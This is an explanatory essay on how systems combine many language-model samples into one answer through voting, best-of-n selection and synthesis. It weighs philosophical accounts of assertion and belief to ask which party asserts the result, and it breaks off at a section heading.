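# Whose assertion is an answer assembled from many AI samples?

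## How one answer is made from many samples, and what it takes to assert something

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use one to answer the questions people type. Often the model runs once, from the first word to the last, and the user reads the result. But many systems run the model several times on the same question and combine the results into one answer. Some count votes, some score the results and pick one, and some run the model again to write a new answer from all the earlier ones. Engineers do this mainly because it raises accuracy, but it also makes it hard to say who or what has told the user that something is true.

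### From one model to many trajectories

Each run of a language model produces only probabilities for the next piece of text, not a whole answer. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "New Orleans is in". The system splits the prompt into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a long series of calculations, in which information flows from earlier tokens to later ones. The last calculation gives a probability for every token that might come next, which in a good model is high for "Louisiana" and low for "banana". To produce text, the system picks a token, adds it to the end of the prompt, and runs the model again on the longer prompt.

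Multiplying these probabilities along a whole text gives the probability of that text. Given a question, a model therefore assigns a probability to every reply it could produce, and this is called its output distribution. A procedure outside the model then uses the distribution to generate a reply. It can use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and gives more or less the same reply each time, or sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, as most now do on hard questions, one complete draw consists of the reasoning text and the answer it ends in, together called a trajectory.

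Repeated runs disagree because every token depends on the tokens before it. Two runs on the same prompt can diverge at the tenth word, when by chance one sets up an equation and the other starts listing cases, and they may never converge again. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that an early arithmetic slip or a misreading of the question can shape everything after it. They also distinguish this random variation from systematic error. Drawing more samples can average out the randomness but doesn't remove a mistake that the runs share, so ten runs that agree may all be wrong for the same reason.

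Different reasoning texts can end in the same answer. An answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that end in it, and the probabilities of all the answers form the answer distribution. The most probable text may not end in the most probable answer if many more texts end in a different one.

### Voting, selection and synthesis

One way to make a single answer from many samples is to take a vote. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 chains of reasoning for each question, took the final answer from each (for arithmetic, the first number after the words "The answer is"), discarded the reasoning and returned the most common answer. With Google's PaLM-540B model, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%. They attributed the gain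 to the fact that correct reasoning can take many routes to the same answer, while mistakes tend to produce different answers. Voting needs answers short enough to match exactly, so it does not suit essays or computer programs. It also fails when the right answer is in the minority. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) notes that the vote then amplifies the error.

In best-of-n selection, a system produces n trajectories and a selector picks one to return unchanged. The selector may be a model trained to score solutions, a test that runs a candidate program, a proof checker, or the same language model acting as judge. It can return an answer that only one trajectory reached. *PoTRE* (2026) reports on 170 tasks where wrong candidates outnumbered right ones, so a vote would score zero. A model told to read the candidates, trust its instinct and pick one recovered the right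 answer in 49 of the tasks (29%). That figure leaves out any tasks where the majority was right and the same judge would have picked a wrong answer.

In synthesis, a further run gets the question together with the trajectories, or summaries of them, and writes a new answer. Google has described Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini model, as working this way. In the account that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in August 2025, Deep Think generates many ideas at once and may revise or combine them before it answers. It is less clear how often the final run adds anything. In *KARL* (2026), which describes a system for answering questions from collections of documents, the final run read five candidates and wrote a better answer than any of them 23.7% of the time on one benchmark. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), though, cites earlier findings that a synthesised answer is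 often just a copy of one input. These findings can both be true. A better answer to an open-ended question may also just be fuller, without making any claim that the candidates lacked. But Meng and Zhang (2026) note in *ODSA* that a run of this kind can reach an answer that none of its inputs contained.

Meng and Zhang also compared the three methods on the same samples, at roughly equal cost, using 50 very hard questions written by experts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three repeats.

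| Model | One run | Vote | Model as judge picks one | Model writes a new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B-IT | 42.7 | 44.7 | 37.3 | 60.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 | 52.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.0 | 65.3 | 74.7 | 69.3 |

Each of the fifty questions is worth two points, so the small gaps mean little. But Gemma's 23-point gap implies that on at least about a dozen questions, the same model and the same samples led to different answers depending only on the final step.

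### Ten trajectories and four answers

In a simplified case, a user asks a question and the system draws ten trajectories. Four end in answer A, three in B and three in C, and no two of these answers can both be true.

- If the system takes a vote, it returns A, although six of the ten trajectories ended in something else.
- If it uses a selector, and the selector gives its highest score to one of the C trajectories, it returns C.
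- If it runs the model once more on all ten, the new run may notice that the B trajectories and the C trajectories each contain a slip that the other group avoided. It corrects both slips and writes D, which none of the ten had reached.

All three cases use the same model and the same ten samples, and in each one the user sees a plain sentence that presents something as true. Whose answer is A, whose is C, and whose is D?

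### What an assertion is

To assert something is to claim that it is so. The logician Gottlob Frege saw that this takes more than producing a sentence of the right form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* gives the example "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street." Anyone who asserts this utters the words "it is raining" without asserting that it is raining. Likewise, each of the ten trajectories ends in a declarative sentence, but that alone does not show that anything has asserted A four times and B three times before the user reads anything.

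Philosophers disagree about what has to be added. On a view that goes back at least to Kant, an assertion expresses a belief. But liars assert what they do not believe, so Max Black and Donald Davidson proposed the weaker view that a speaker who asserts something represents herself as believing it. This would help to explain why "It is raining but I don't believe that it is raining" sounds absurd even though it could be true. On views of this kind, to find out who asserts A, we have to look for a party that believes A or at least presents itself as believing it.

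In the 1990s Timothy Williamson started a different line of thought, on which assertion is the speech act governed by the rule that one must assert something only if one knows it. An utterance that breaks the rule is still an assertion, because the rule still applies to the speaker. Part of Williamson's case rests on lotteries. It seems wrong to tell a ticket holder flatly "Your ticket did not win" just because the odds were a million to one against it, and longer odds do not help. If Williamson is right, a high probability is not enough to license an assertion, which should worry anyone who wants to return an answer because it came up often.

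Others think the rule requires something weaker than knowledge: that the claim be true, that the speaker believe it, or that she have good grounds for it. Jennifer Lackey gives the example of Stella, a schoolteacher and convinced creationist who knows that the scientific evidence favours evolution and tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Most people find nothing improper in that. Early experiments on ordinary speakers' judgments seemed to favour the knowledge rule. Later experiments asked whether an assertion was permissible instead of what the speaker should say, and their results mostly favour good grounds. Whichever rule is correct, if Stella properly asserts what she does not believe, then who asserts D and who believes D may be separate questions for the ten trajectories.

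Other philosophers emphasize what happens after an assertion. For Charles Peirce, someone who asserts a thing becomes liable to penalties if it turns out false and there is no good excuse. Robert Brandom adds that the speaker takes on a duty to defend the claim against legitimate challenges, and in return the hearer may rely on it and assert what follows from it. John MacFarlane allows the speaker to pass a challenge on to someone else whose word she was relying on, but holds that she can end the commitment only by withdrawing the claim. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) say that hearers expect a person who asserts something to defend it, explain the reasons for it, avoid contradicting it a moment later, and retract it if it proves unsupported. They find that advanced chatbots do all of this to an impressive degree, though whether chatbots can assert anything at all is disputed.

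On this view, we must instead find a party that can take on a commitment about C, or that others can hold to one. That party need not have anything like a belief in C.

### Who utters, who composes, who is committed

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) divides the role of speaker into three. The animator physically produces the words. The author chooses the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the one whose position the words state and who is committed to them.

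In everyday talk one person does all three jobs, so people rarely notice that there are three. Institutions divide them among different people. In *Participation*, Goodwin and Goodwin (2004) mention a head of state's press secretary, who utters words that a speechwriter composed and the head of state answers for. Goffman's own examples include a person who reads a deposition aloud and an interpreter who translates a speech as it is given. If the politician giving that speech is reading a text that somebody else wrote, the listener hears the interpreter's voice and the speechwriter's composition, while the politician answers for the claims.

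These cases are easy to sort out because a person does each job. The three ways of combining trajectories divide the jobs more strangely. The animator is the easiest to identify, since something has to put the words on the screen, and it matters little whether we pick the app or the server.

In the vote, four trajectories reached A, each through its own reasoning, and the counting rule kept the answer and discarded the reasoning. There is no more reason to credit one of the four than another with composing what the user reads. With a selector, a single trajectory composed the whole text but had no influence on whether it would reach anybody. Goffman's author chooses both the sentiment and the wording, but here the trajectory produced the wording and the selector determined that C would go to the user instead of A or B. The author of D is easier to identify because the last run wrote it, though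 it worked from ten texts that earlier runs had produced.

Real systems can divide the work further. In Meng and Zhang's framework, one running conversation assigns tasks and chooses which solution to put forward, but writes no part of the answer itself. Separate runs write the solutions, and another run tries to refute the chosen one before it goes out. In their experiments, the same model did every job, so counting runs instead of models could raise the number of candidate authors from one to dozens.

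Goffman's principal is both the one whose beliefs the words express and the one who is committed to what they say. A head of state normally fits both descriptions, but with D they could easily apply to different parties. If anything believes D, it is most likely the final run, which compared the ten attempts and worked out where they went wrong. But if a user acts on D and comes to harm, the complaint will go to a company rather than to a program run that ended seconds after it began, and quite possibly nobody at that company has ever thought about the question D answers.

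### Two accounts of belief

Whether anything in the system believes A depends partly on what beliefs are. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes two traditions. Interpretationists, among them Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that something has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and beliefs and desires are the best way to explain it, whatever is going on inside. A chess program that keeps defending its queen would go a small way toward meeting these conditions. Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that believing it is raining means having an inner state that represents rain and plays the right role in causing what one does next.

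The two accounts rarely disagree about people, because people who act as if it is raining usually have something in their heads that represents rain. Both accounts are harder to apply to language models. Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs may be instability, since a slight change in the wording of a question can change the output a great deal. The ten trajectories are a harder case, because they varied even though the wording stayed the same.

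They sketch two replies. Perhaps each session with a model is a separate agent, with its own beliefs that last as long as the session. Or perhaps one steady goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind all the varied outputs, and the model does not always write what it believes. If each session is a separate agent, the example would involve ten short-lived believers who disagree, with no obvious reason why the four that reached A should represent the rest. An interpretationist could instead treat the answers that finally reach users as the behaviour to explain. If those answers are steady and sensible, the pattern, and so the belief, might belong to the whole system and not to any of the runs inside it.

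For practical reasons, Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look inside the model. The usual way to find out what a person believes is to offer bets, but a model cannot collect its winnings and shows no sign of wanting them. Researchers can, however, read every number inside a model, which they cannot do with a brain. So Herrmann and Levinstein propose searching for an internal mark that tags sentences as true or false. A common tool for this is a probe, a small separate program that uses some of the model's internal numbers, but not the prompt, to estimate what the model takes to be true.

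A probe can pick up on something that merely correlates with truth, so finding such a pattern would not settle the matter. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore set four standards. The pattern should be accurate on matters where the model is expected to be well informed, be coherent across related claims, and work the same way across subjects, and the model should actually use it in working out what to write. A pattern can meet these standards to varying degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model has one that meets them well enough.

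On this kind of account, a rule that counts votes has no beliefs, because it only compares strings of characters and contains no representation of the subject. A model acting as judge could be a believer, and so could the run that writes D, but how many believers there are is unclear. Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish what a model stores in its weights, the fixed numbers set by training, from the temporary activity that a prompt sets off. All ten trajectories share the same weights, but each has its own activity. There may be ten believers behind them if the relevant belief lies in the temporary activity, but at most one if it is stored in the weights, and that one may have produced A, B and C without changing its belief.

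### The candidates

There are six candidates for the speaker behind A, C and D. The first is the model, with the samples used to find out which answer it favours. The second is the selector, or more generally whatever determines which answer goes out. The third, which may be more appealing in D, is the final writer, with the earlier samples treated as its thinking. The fourth is the composite system of model, sampling procedure and combining rule, which would assert things much as a committee does. The fifth is the company that runs the system and speaks through it, as a head of state speaks through a press secretary. The sixth possibility is that nobody asserts the answer, and the user has read a sentence that only looks like an assertion.

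## The view that the answer is the model's own, found by counting its samples

Of the six candidates, the model has the simplest claim to A. It wrote all ten strings of characters, and the vote compared them and returned the most common one. Similarly, someone who struggles with a friend's handwriting might ask her to write out a phone number five times and go with the most common digits. The friend is still the one who gave the number, even though the reader did the counting.

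The comparison works because she is trying to write one number, and each attempt is a more or less legible copy of it. Anyone who thinks A is the model's own answer needs something similar behind the ten trajectories. The obvious candidate is the answer distribution, in which one answer is usually more probable than any other. The vote is a way of finding that answer. In that sense the model favours one answer, and the vote adds nothing to its content.

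### What a vote estimates

In self-consistency, the standard form of voting, Wang and colleagues start with a prompt that contains a few solved problems (eight for arithmetic) followed by the new question. They sample $m$ outputs and split each one into a reasoning text $r_i$ and a final answer $a_i$. The system then returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$$

The term $\mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$ is 1 if trajectory $i$ ended in answer $a$ and 0 if it didn't, so the sum is the number of trajectories that ended in $a$. "Arg max" means the answer with the largest sum. For the ten trajectories, the sums are 4 for A, 3 for B and 3 for C.

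The reasoning texts do not appear in the formula. Wang and colleagues describe this as marginalizing them out, the usual term in probability theory for adding up over everything one is not asking about. The quantity behind the vote is

$$P(a \mid \text{question}) = \sum_{r} P(r, a \mid \text{question})$$

where the sum runs over every reasoning text the model could write. Nobody can compute it directly, because there are far too many such texts. But each sample ends in $a$ with exactly this probability, so the share of samples that end in $a$ is an estimate of it.

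Suppose the model gives probability 0.20 to one text that ends in answer Y and 0.10 to each of four different texts that end in answer X, with the remaining 0.40 spread thinly across dozens of other answers. The most likely single text ends in Y, but a random sample ends in X with probability 0.40, so a vote over many samples returns X. "The model's answer" could mean either one. The case for the vote is that X better reflects what the model does when it works on the question, since the model is twice as likely to reach X as Y.

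Wang and colleagues ran something close to a test of this. Using Google's PaLM-540B on school mathematics problems, they weighted each sample by the probability of its full text instead of counting it once. That probability is a product of many numbers below one, so small differences compound and a single text can outweigh all the rest. Weighting gave 59.9% accuracy, not much above the 56.5% of greedy decoding, while the plain count gave 74.4%. Correcting the weights for length made them nearly equal and brought accuracy back up to 74.1%.

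### Voting as a special case of an older method

Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, show that self-consistency is a case of minimum Bayes risk decoding, a method that researchers in machine translation used long before chatbots. The idea is to treat the model's own distribution as a guide to what the right output might be, and to choose the candidate that would do best on average:

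$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y'} \sum_{y} G(y, y')\, p(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to text $y$, and the gain $G(y, y')$ measures how good candidate $y'$ would be if $y$ were the right output.

The text the method picks depends on how the gain is defined. If the gain is 1 when two texts are identical and 0 otherwise, the method picks the most likely text. In the example, the Y text scores 0.20 and each X text scores 0.10, so the method picks Y. If the gain is instead 1 whenever the two final answers match, the Y text still scores 0.20 but each X text now scores 0.40, so the method picks X. Self-consistency is this second rule, estimated from samples. In translation, two good outputs rarely match word for word, so the gain is usually some measure of similarity, and the method returns the translation most like the others.

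This helps the view by giving a principled reason for counting. For anyone who takes the model's probabilities at face value and cares only about the final answer, the winner of a large vote is the best choice available. But it also shows that somebody had to decide what counts as agreement, and that decision can affect the output. Bertsch and colleagues cite findings that the method prefers shorter sentences when the gain is BLEU, a standard score for overlap in wording, and gets more names and numbers wrong when the gain is COMET, a learned score that is not very sensitive to them. Such effects have little room to arise when the answer is a whole number, so the claim that a vote adds no content is most convincing for mathematics and gets weaker as answers get longer.

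Sampling settings can also change which answer is the model's favourite. Wang and colleagues sampled from PaLM-540B at a temperature of 0.7, which sharpens the distribution by making probable tokens more probable, and allowed only the 40 most probable tokens at each step. If a sampler made each text's probability proportional to its square, the Y text in the example would have weight 0.04, the same as the four X texts combined. With any more sharpening, Y would win. Wang and colleagues found that the gains from voting held up across the settings they tried, but a vote still finds the model's favourite under particular settings that an engineer chose.

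### From five runs to infinitely many

If there are only two possible answers, and one run reaches the first with probability $p$, then the chance that a majority of $k$ runs reaches it (for odd $k$) is

$$P_k = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j} p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $j$ of the $k$ runs end in the first answer. If each run has a 60% chance of ending in that answer, a majority vote over 5 runs returns it 68% of the time, over 25 runs about 85% of the time, and over 101 runs about 98% of the time. The number of runs needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the top two answers, so with a split of 51% to 49%, reaching 98% takes about 10,000 runs.

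*Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) studies majority voting as the number of runs grows without limit. Despite its name, it does not concern selectors that score each trajectory. The paper proves that if one answer is strictly more probable than every other, the voting procedure returns it with probability 1 in the limit. It also gives a rule for stopping early. After each run, the system uses the counts so far to calculate how likely the current leader is to be the model's most probable answer, and stops once the evidence is strong enough. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B needed about three runs per problem on average to match a fixed vote of ten, and about ten to match a fixed vote of a hundred.

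The best argument for the view is probably the limiting case. With enough samples, the answer no longer depends on which ones the system drew. The weights, the prompt and the sampling settings determine it completely, so it would be strange to credit it to particular samples or to luck.

Ten runs are far from the limit, though. If we start with no idea how the probability divides among A, B and C, the kind of calculation that Komiyama and colleagues use gives only about a 48% chance that A is the model's most probable answer after a count of 4–3–3. So even someone who accepts the view should hesitate to call A the model's own answer, and can say at most that A is the best available guess at it.

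As the number of samples grows, the vote converges on the model's most frequent answer, which may be wrong. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B judge whether a coding agent's work met each item on a checklist. On the one-fifth of items where the model was wrong more often than right, a single call was correct 10.5% of the time, a vote of three 6.5%, a vote of seven 2.4% and a vote of nine 0%. The vote of nine had to score zero because the same nine calls were used to sort the items into groups, but the formula does predict that accuracy falls as the vote gets larger whenever $p$ is below one half.

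With more than two possible answers, the right one can lose the vote even when it is fairly common. If 30% of runs reach it and 45% reach the same wrong answer, a vote over many runs will almost never be right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) found that voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond for one small model, and on 65.7% for another. *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result of this kind. Under certain assumptions about the gain, its upper bound on the error of minimum Bayes risk decoding has two parts. One part halves when the number of samples quadruples. The other depends on how far the model's distribution is from that of human writers, and more sampling does not reduce it.

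These failures support the view that the answer is the model's own. Large votes don't reliably give the right answer to questions that most runs get wrong, and the errors they return are the model's errors. If large votes were reliably right on such questions, we would have to look for another source of knowledge in the system.

### How much voting adds for reasoning models

In 2022, the method of Wang and colleagues raised PaLM-540B's score on school mathematics problems by 17.9 points and raised the score of a version of GPT-3 on the same problems from 60.1% to 78.0%. They contrasted their method with ordinary ensembles, in which engineers train several models and combine the outputs. They called it a "self-ensemble" because it works on top of a single model. This description is very close to the view that the answer is the model's own.

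Models that write out long reasoning before they answer have less to gain from voting, mostly because they get more right on the first try. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared eight open models and model settings on MATH-500. Going from one sample to a vote of eight added 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the others. But the reasoning models had much less room for improvement, and both groups gained almost the same fraction of what was possible, about a quarter. On four other benchmarks combined, voting achieved 16% of the possible improvement for the reasoning models and 9% for the others.

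Komiyama and colleagues report the accuracy of one run and of the limiting vote, which they estimated from at least 80 runs per problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of their eleven models. AIME 2025 is an American mathematics contest.

| Model | AIME 2025, one run | AIME 2025, limit | GPQA Diamond, one run | GPQA Diamond, limit | MATH-500, one run | MATH-500, limit |
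|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.4 | 90.0 | 64.2 | 72.2 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 64.3 | 83.3 | 65.8 | 72.7 | 87.8 | 94.4 |
| MetaStone-S1-32B | 74.7 | 80.0 | 67.0 | 70.7 | 94.7 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 85.8 | 90.0 | 72.0 | 73.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth more than three points. Even so, the gains from voting of 15.6 points for GPT-OSS-20B and 19.0 for Phi-4-reasoning are in the same range as PaLM-540B's in 2022. For Qwen3, the strongest model in the table, voting adds about four points on AIME and around one on the other two sets. Voting still seems to help a lot when a model's runs often make different mistakes, and very little when they already mostly agree.

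Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested more directly whether there is a settled favourite answer for the vote to find. They gave 150 recent contest problems to three open reasoning models and took a vote of 16 runs, which was right 78.4% of the time. Then they ran the same model eight more times and replaced the original answer only if enough of the new runs agreed on a different one. They never replaced an answer when they required seven of the eight to agree, and rarely did so even when they required only five.

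That is strong support on the questions the models got right, where the extra runs usually confirmed the vote. But when the vote was wrong, most often no five of the eight new runs agreed on an answer. On many of those questions, there may be no answer that underlies the trajectories the way the phone number underlies the friend's five attempts. One answer is nearly always the most probable, but its lead may be slight.

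### One person asked twice

People also give different answers when asked the same question again. In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked participants for their best guesses on eight general-knowledge questions, then, without warning, asked for a second, different guess at each. According to *Measuring the crowd within again*, a pre-registered replication, they found that the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate overall than a single guess, and that the benefit was larger for a group who gave their second guesses three weeks later. The delay presumably made the second guess less dependent on the first. Separate runs of a model are more like the delayed guesses, since no run has access to what another wrote.

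The robustness of the effect is still disputed, according to *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* (2024). The effect also seems to vanish with practice. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise* (2021), Fiechter and Kornell showed people between 50 and 100 asterisks and asked how many there were. Averaging a person's own estimates helped beginners. After twelve practice trials with feedback, people became much more accurate but gave nearly the same estimate every time, and averaging stopped helping. The strongest reasoning models are roughly like the people who had practiced.

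Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Wisdom of the Machines*, when they asked three models to estimate the weights of people and objects from photographs. Sampling one model repeatedly gave no significant benefit, but combining different models did help. They also point out that averaging and voting are the same kind of operation, since the average minimizes the total squared distance from the guesses and the majority answer minimizes the number of mismatches.

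When a psychologist averages one participant's guesses, it is natural to call the result the participant's estimate, not the psychologist's. If repeated guesses can reveal a person's estimate, repeated runs should be able to reveal a model's.

But an estimate is not yet an assertion. Suppose Anna guesses 60 and later 80, and the psychologist reports, "Anna says 70." Anna could fairly object that she never said so, even if she accepts 70 as a summary of what she thinks. Voting is less open to this objection than averaging, because the model did write A four times. However, Anna can hear the number 70 and decide whether to stand by it, whereas in a plain vote no run of the model receives the result.

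### A distribution addresses nobody

A speaker makes an assertion at a particular time, usually to somebody, but a probability distribution is not an event and has no audience. Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, makes a related point in an article on how chatbots differ from human conversation partners. The sampling procedure is only a short script, and engineers can get very different text from the same model by rewriting it, for example to draw the third most probable word every time. Shiller argues that the choice of procedure shows what kinds of response we want to see, and that for the models, "plausibly, there is no response they want to give".

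A high probability also doesn't have to mean endorsement. Shiller imagines a model trained mostly on libertarian texts and occasionally on socialist ones. After "taxation is", it will give "theft" a high probability and "just" a lower one. It has to keep track of both outlooks to predict well, but it doesn't need to agree with either. In another of Shiller's examples, someone has to predict how often students will choose each option in a multiple-choice test. A good predictor can expect many students to choose a particular wrong answer without believing that answer is correct.

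A defender can reply that this fits a model trained only to predict text better than it fits one trained to solve problems. When training rewards correct final answers, a high probability for X reflects which ways of working through the problem the training strengthened, rather than a forecast of what some writer would put. The samples that end in X also contain working that leads there. Shiller allows that training on human preferences may bring a model closer to the assistant whose lines it writes. As for the missing audience, a person's dispositions don't address anybody either. Anna's disposition to say "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia is a fact about her even while she is asleep, and it explains why "Canberra" is her answer when she speaks.

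The reply explains why the content of A might belong to the model, but it changes what the view is about, because it leaves open what performs the act of telling the user that A. The four trajectories that ended in A did so before anything had determined that A would reach the user, and the counting rule that determined this operates without any understanding of the question. This may not trouble someone who thinks that assertion expresses belief, since the belief, if there is one, would be the model's. But it is a problem for someone who follows Peirce or Brandom in requiring a party that can take on a commitment, because a distribution cannot do that.

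### The favoured answer can be one that most runs deny

In the vote over ten trajectories, six ended in something other than A. In real cases, the winning answer can have an even smaller share. Komiyama and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B 85 times on each AIME 2025 problem. On problem 13, the winning answer was 204, with 17 runs, so four out of five runs gave a different answer. With Phi-4-reasoning, the winning answer on problem 30 had 48 of 160 runs. Both winning answers were correct. On problem 15, both models most often answered 147, and none of their 245 runs reached the correct answer, 735.

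The result of the vote also depends on how the question is put. If the question is which of A, B and C is true, A wins with four of the ten trajectories. If it is only whether A is true, the same ten trajectories count as six votes for "no" and four for "yes", so A loses.

Defenders can say that favouring an answer means ranking it above each alternative, which doesn't require giving it more than half the probability. A detective with five suspects may think the butler is more likely to be guilty than any of the others, but still probably innocent. If she is pressed for a name and gives the butler's, that answer is her own.

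But she is offering a guess, and she would normally say so. The system shows the user the same kind of flat statement for problem 13 as for problem 1, where all 85 runs agreed. Williamson used lottery tickets to argue that even overwhelming odds don't justify a flat assertion, and here the odds are four to one against, if vote shares can be treated as odds at all. So if the speaker is the model as revealed by its whole distribution of answers, "The answer is 204" misstates its position. The sentence does match the 17 runs that ended with 204, but it is unclear why those runs should count as the model's answer when the other 68 were just as definite.

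A designer could fix this by having the system show the vote share, add "best guess", or decline to answer when the lead is small. Each would bring the output closer to what the distribution of samples supports. But the need for such fixes suggests that voting does contribute something. Although it doesn't change the content of the answer, it hides the disagreement among the samples and so presents a tentative preference as a settled claim.

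### When something other than counting decides

Suppose the selector picks C, or the final run writes D. As far as ten samples can show, the model's most likely answer is still A. If the model's own answer is its most likely one, then the system gave the user a different answer, and this view does not yet explain whose assertion that was.

These cases are not unusual. Ma and Zhang found that when a vote of 16 samples was wrong, the correct answer was among the 16 only 43% of the time, so better counting could not have recovered the rest. Having the model write programs and run them did help. When six of eight programs had to agree on a different answer before it replaced the vote, this method corrected about 2.6 wrong votes per hundred cases and spoiled none. Although the model wrote the code, the answer came from executing it. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) compared a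 vote over independent runs with runs that each build on earlier attempts, and the second method was more accurate in 43 of 45 comparisons. Their limit of 4,096 tokens per run may have cut many independent attempts short, which would exaggerate the difference. But the later runs in such a chain are not fresh draws from one distribution, so counting them doesn't estimate which answer the model favours given the question alone.

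When a system pools votes from different models, the winning answer can be one that none of the models favours. Suppose one model answers P in 45% of its runs and R in 40%, another answers Q in 45% and R in 40%, and the remaining answers are scattered. If each model supplies half the runs, R wins with 40% of the combined vote, while P and Q get 22.5% each.

For synthesis, a defender has a reasonable answer if the same model writes both the ten attempts and the final answer. The final run is then one more draw from that model, with the attempts added to the prompt. The model's most common answer may be A when it is given only the question and D when it is also given the attempts, much as a person's answer can change after she reads over her notes. One could check this by repeating the final run a hundred times. This makes D the model's own in some sense, but it gives up the idea that we find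 out whose answer it is by counting samples, since D came from a single run and none of the ten samples had reached it.

The same reply does not apply to C if the selector is a separately trained scoring model or a test program. The model produced the trajectory that ended in C, but it also produced the nine that the selector rejected. C became the answer because of the selector's score, even though the model was more likely to produce a different answer.

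## The view that the answer belongs to whatever selects it

The ten trajectories ended in three answers that cannot all be true. If the model asserted every one of them, it contradicted itself before the user read anything. So perhaps the model only supplied the options, and the selector, whose score sent C to the user, asserted C.

People often treat a statement as belonging to whoever chose it. Suppose a minister's staff give her three drafts of a statement to parliament: in one a hospital will close, in another it will stay open, and in the third she has not decided. She reads out the second. The promise is hers, even though she wrote none of it and the official who did may privately want the hospital to close. Similarly, when a newspaper editor picks one of three unsigned editorials, the chosen one becomes the paper's position, and the other two are nobody's position.

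If trajectories are drafts, no one is committed to their content, so there is no need to explain how one speaker could hold A, B and C at once. In Goffman's terms, the trajectory would still be the author of C's wording, but the selector would be the principal.

The view also draws support from the fact that replacing the selector can change the answer the user gets, even if the model and its ten samples stay the same. How strongly this supports the view depends on how far a selector can shift the output, for which there is an exact formula in the case of best-of-n.

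### How best-of-n reshapes the distribution

For a prompt $x$, the selector gives each of $n$ independent trajectories $y_1, \dots, y_n$ a score $r(x, y_i)$, and the highest score wins. Seen from outside, this is a new distribution over texts, because some texts now come out more often than they would from the model alone, and others less often. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give its formula, assuming that no two texts have exactly the same score:

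$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) = F(y \mid x)^n - F^{-}(y \mid x)^n$$

Here $F(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a single run's text scores no higher than $y$, and $F^{-}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than $y$ only if all $n$ samples do, which has probability $F^n$. Subtracting $(F^{-})^n$, the probability that all $n$ samples score lower than $y$, leaves the probability that the winner is $y$.

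Suppose the model gives answer A with probability 0.4 and answers B and C with probability 0.3 each, and the selector always scores C above B and B above A. With ten samples, the system returns C 97.2% of the time, B 2.8% of the time, and A about once in ten thousand. With the same model, a selector with the opposite ranking would return A 99.4% of the time.

Selection can help rare answers the most. If a model gives some answer only 1% of the time and the selector always scores that answer highest, a system that draws 100 samples will return it as long as it appears at least once. The probability of that is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. A vote over the same samples would normally return a different answer.

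Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far selection has moved the output. For each text the system might return, they take the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made it, then average over what the system returns. For best-of-n, Beirami and colleagues proved that the divergence is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which many papers had given as its exact value. With natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat, this bound is about 1.84 nats at $n = 16$ and 3.62 at $n = 100$. It is close to the true value when the model hardly ever writes the same text twice, but it can be far too high when there are few possible outputs. For a model with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence does not exceed 0.69 nats for any $n$.

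Beirami and colleagues note that a small divergence is desirable because it implies that the model has kept most of its capabilities. But it does not show that the answer is still mostly the model's. In the example with the rare answer, the divergence at $n = 100$ is about 2.27 nats, well below the bound, yet selection has turned an answer the model almost never gives into the one users usually see.

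There is no sharp line between the two distributions either. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduces a variant that picks one of the $n$ samples at random, with probability proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-n. If $\lambda$ is very large, the samples are about equally likely to be picked, and the output closely follows the model's own distribution. An engineer can set $\lambda$ anywhere in between, and there is no obvious value at which the answer stops being the model's and becomes the selector's.

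### Four kinds of selector

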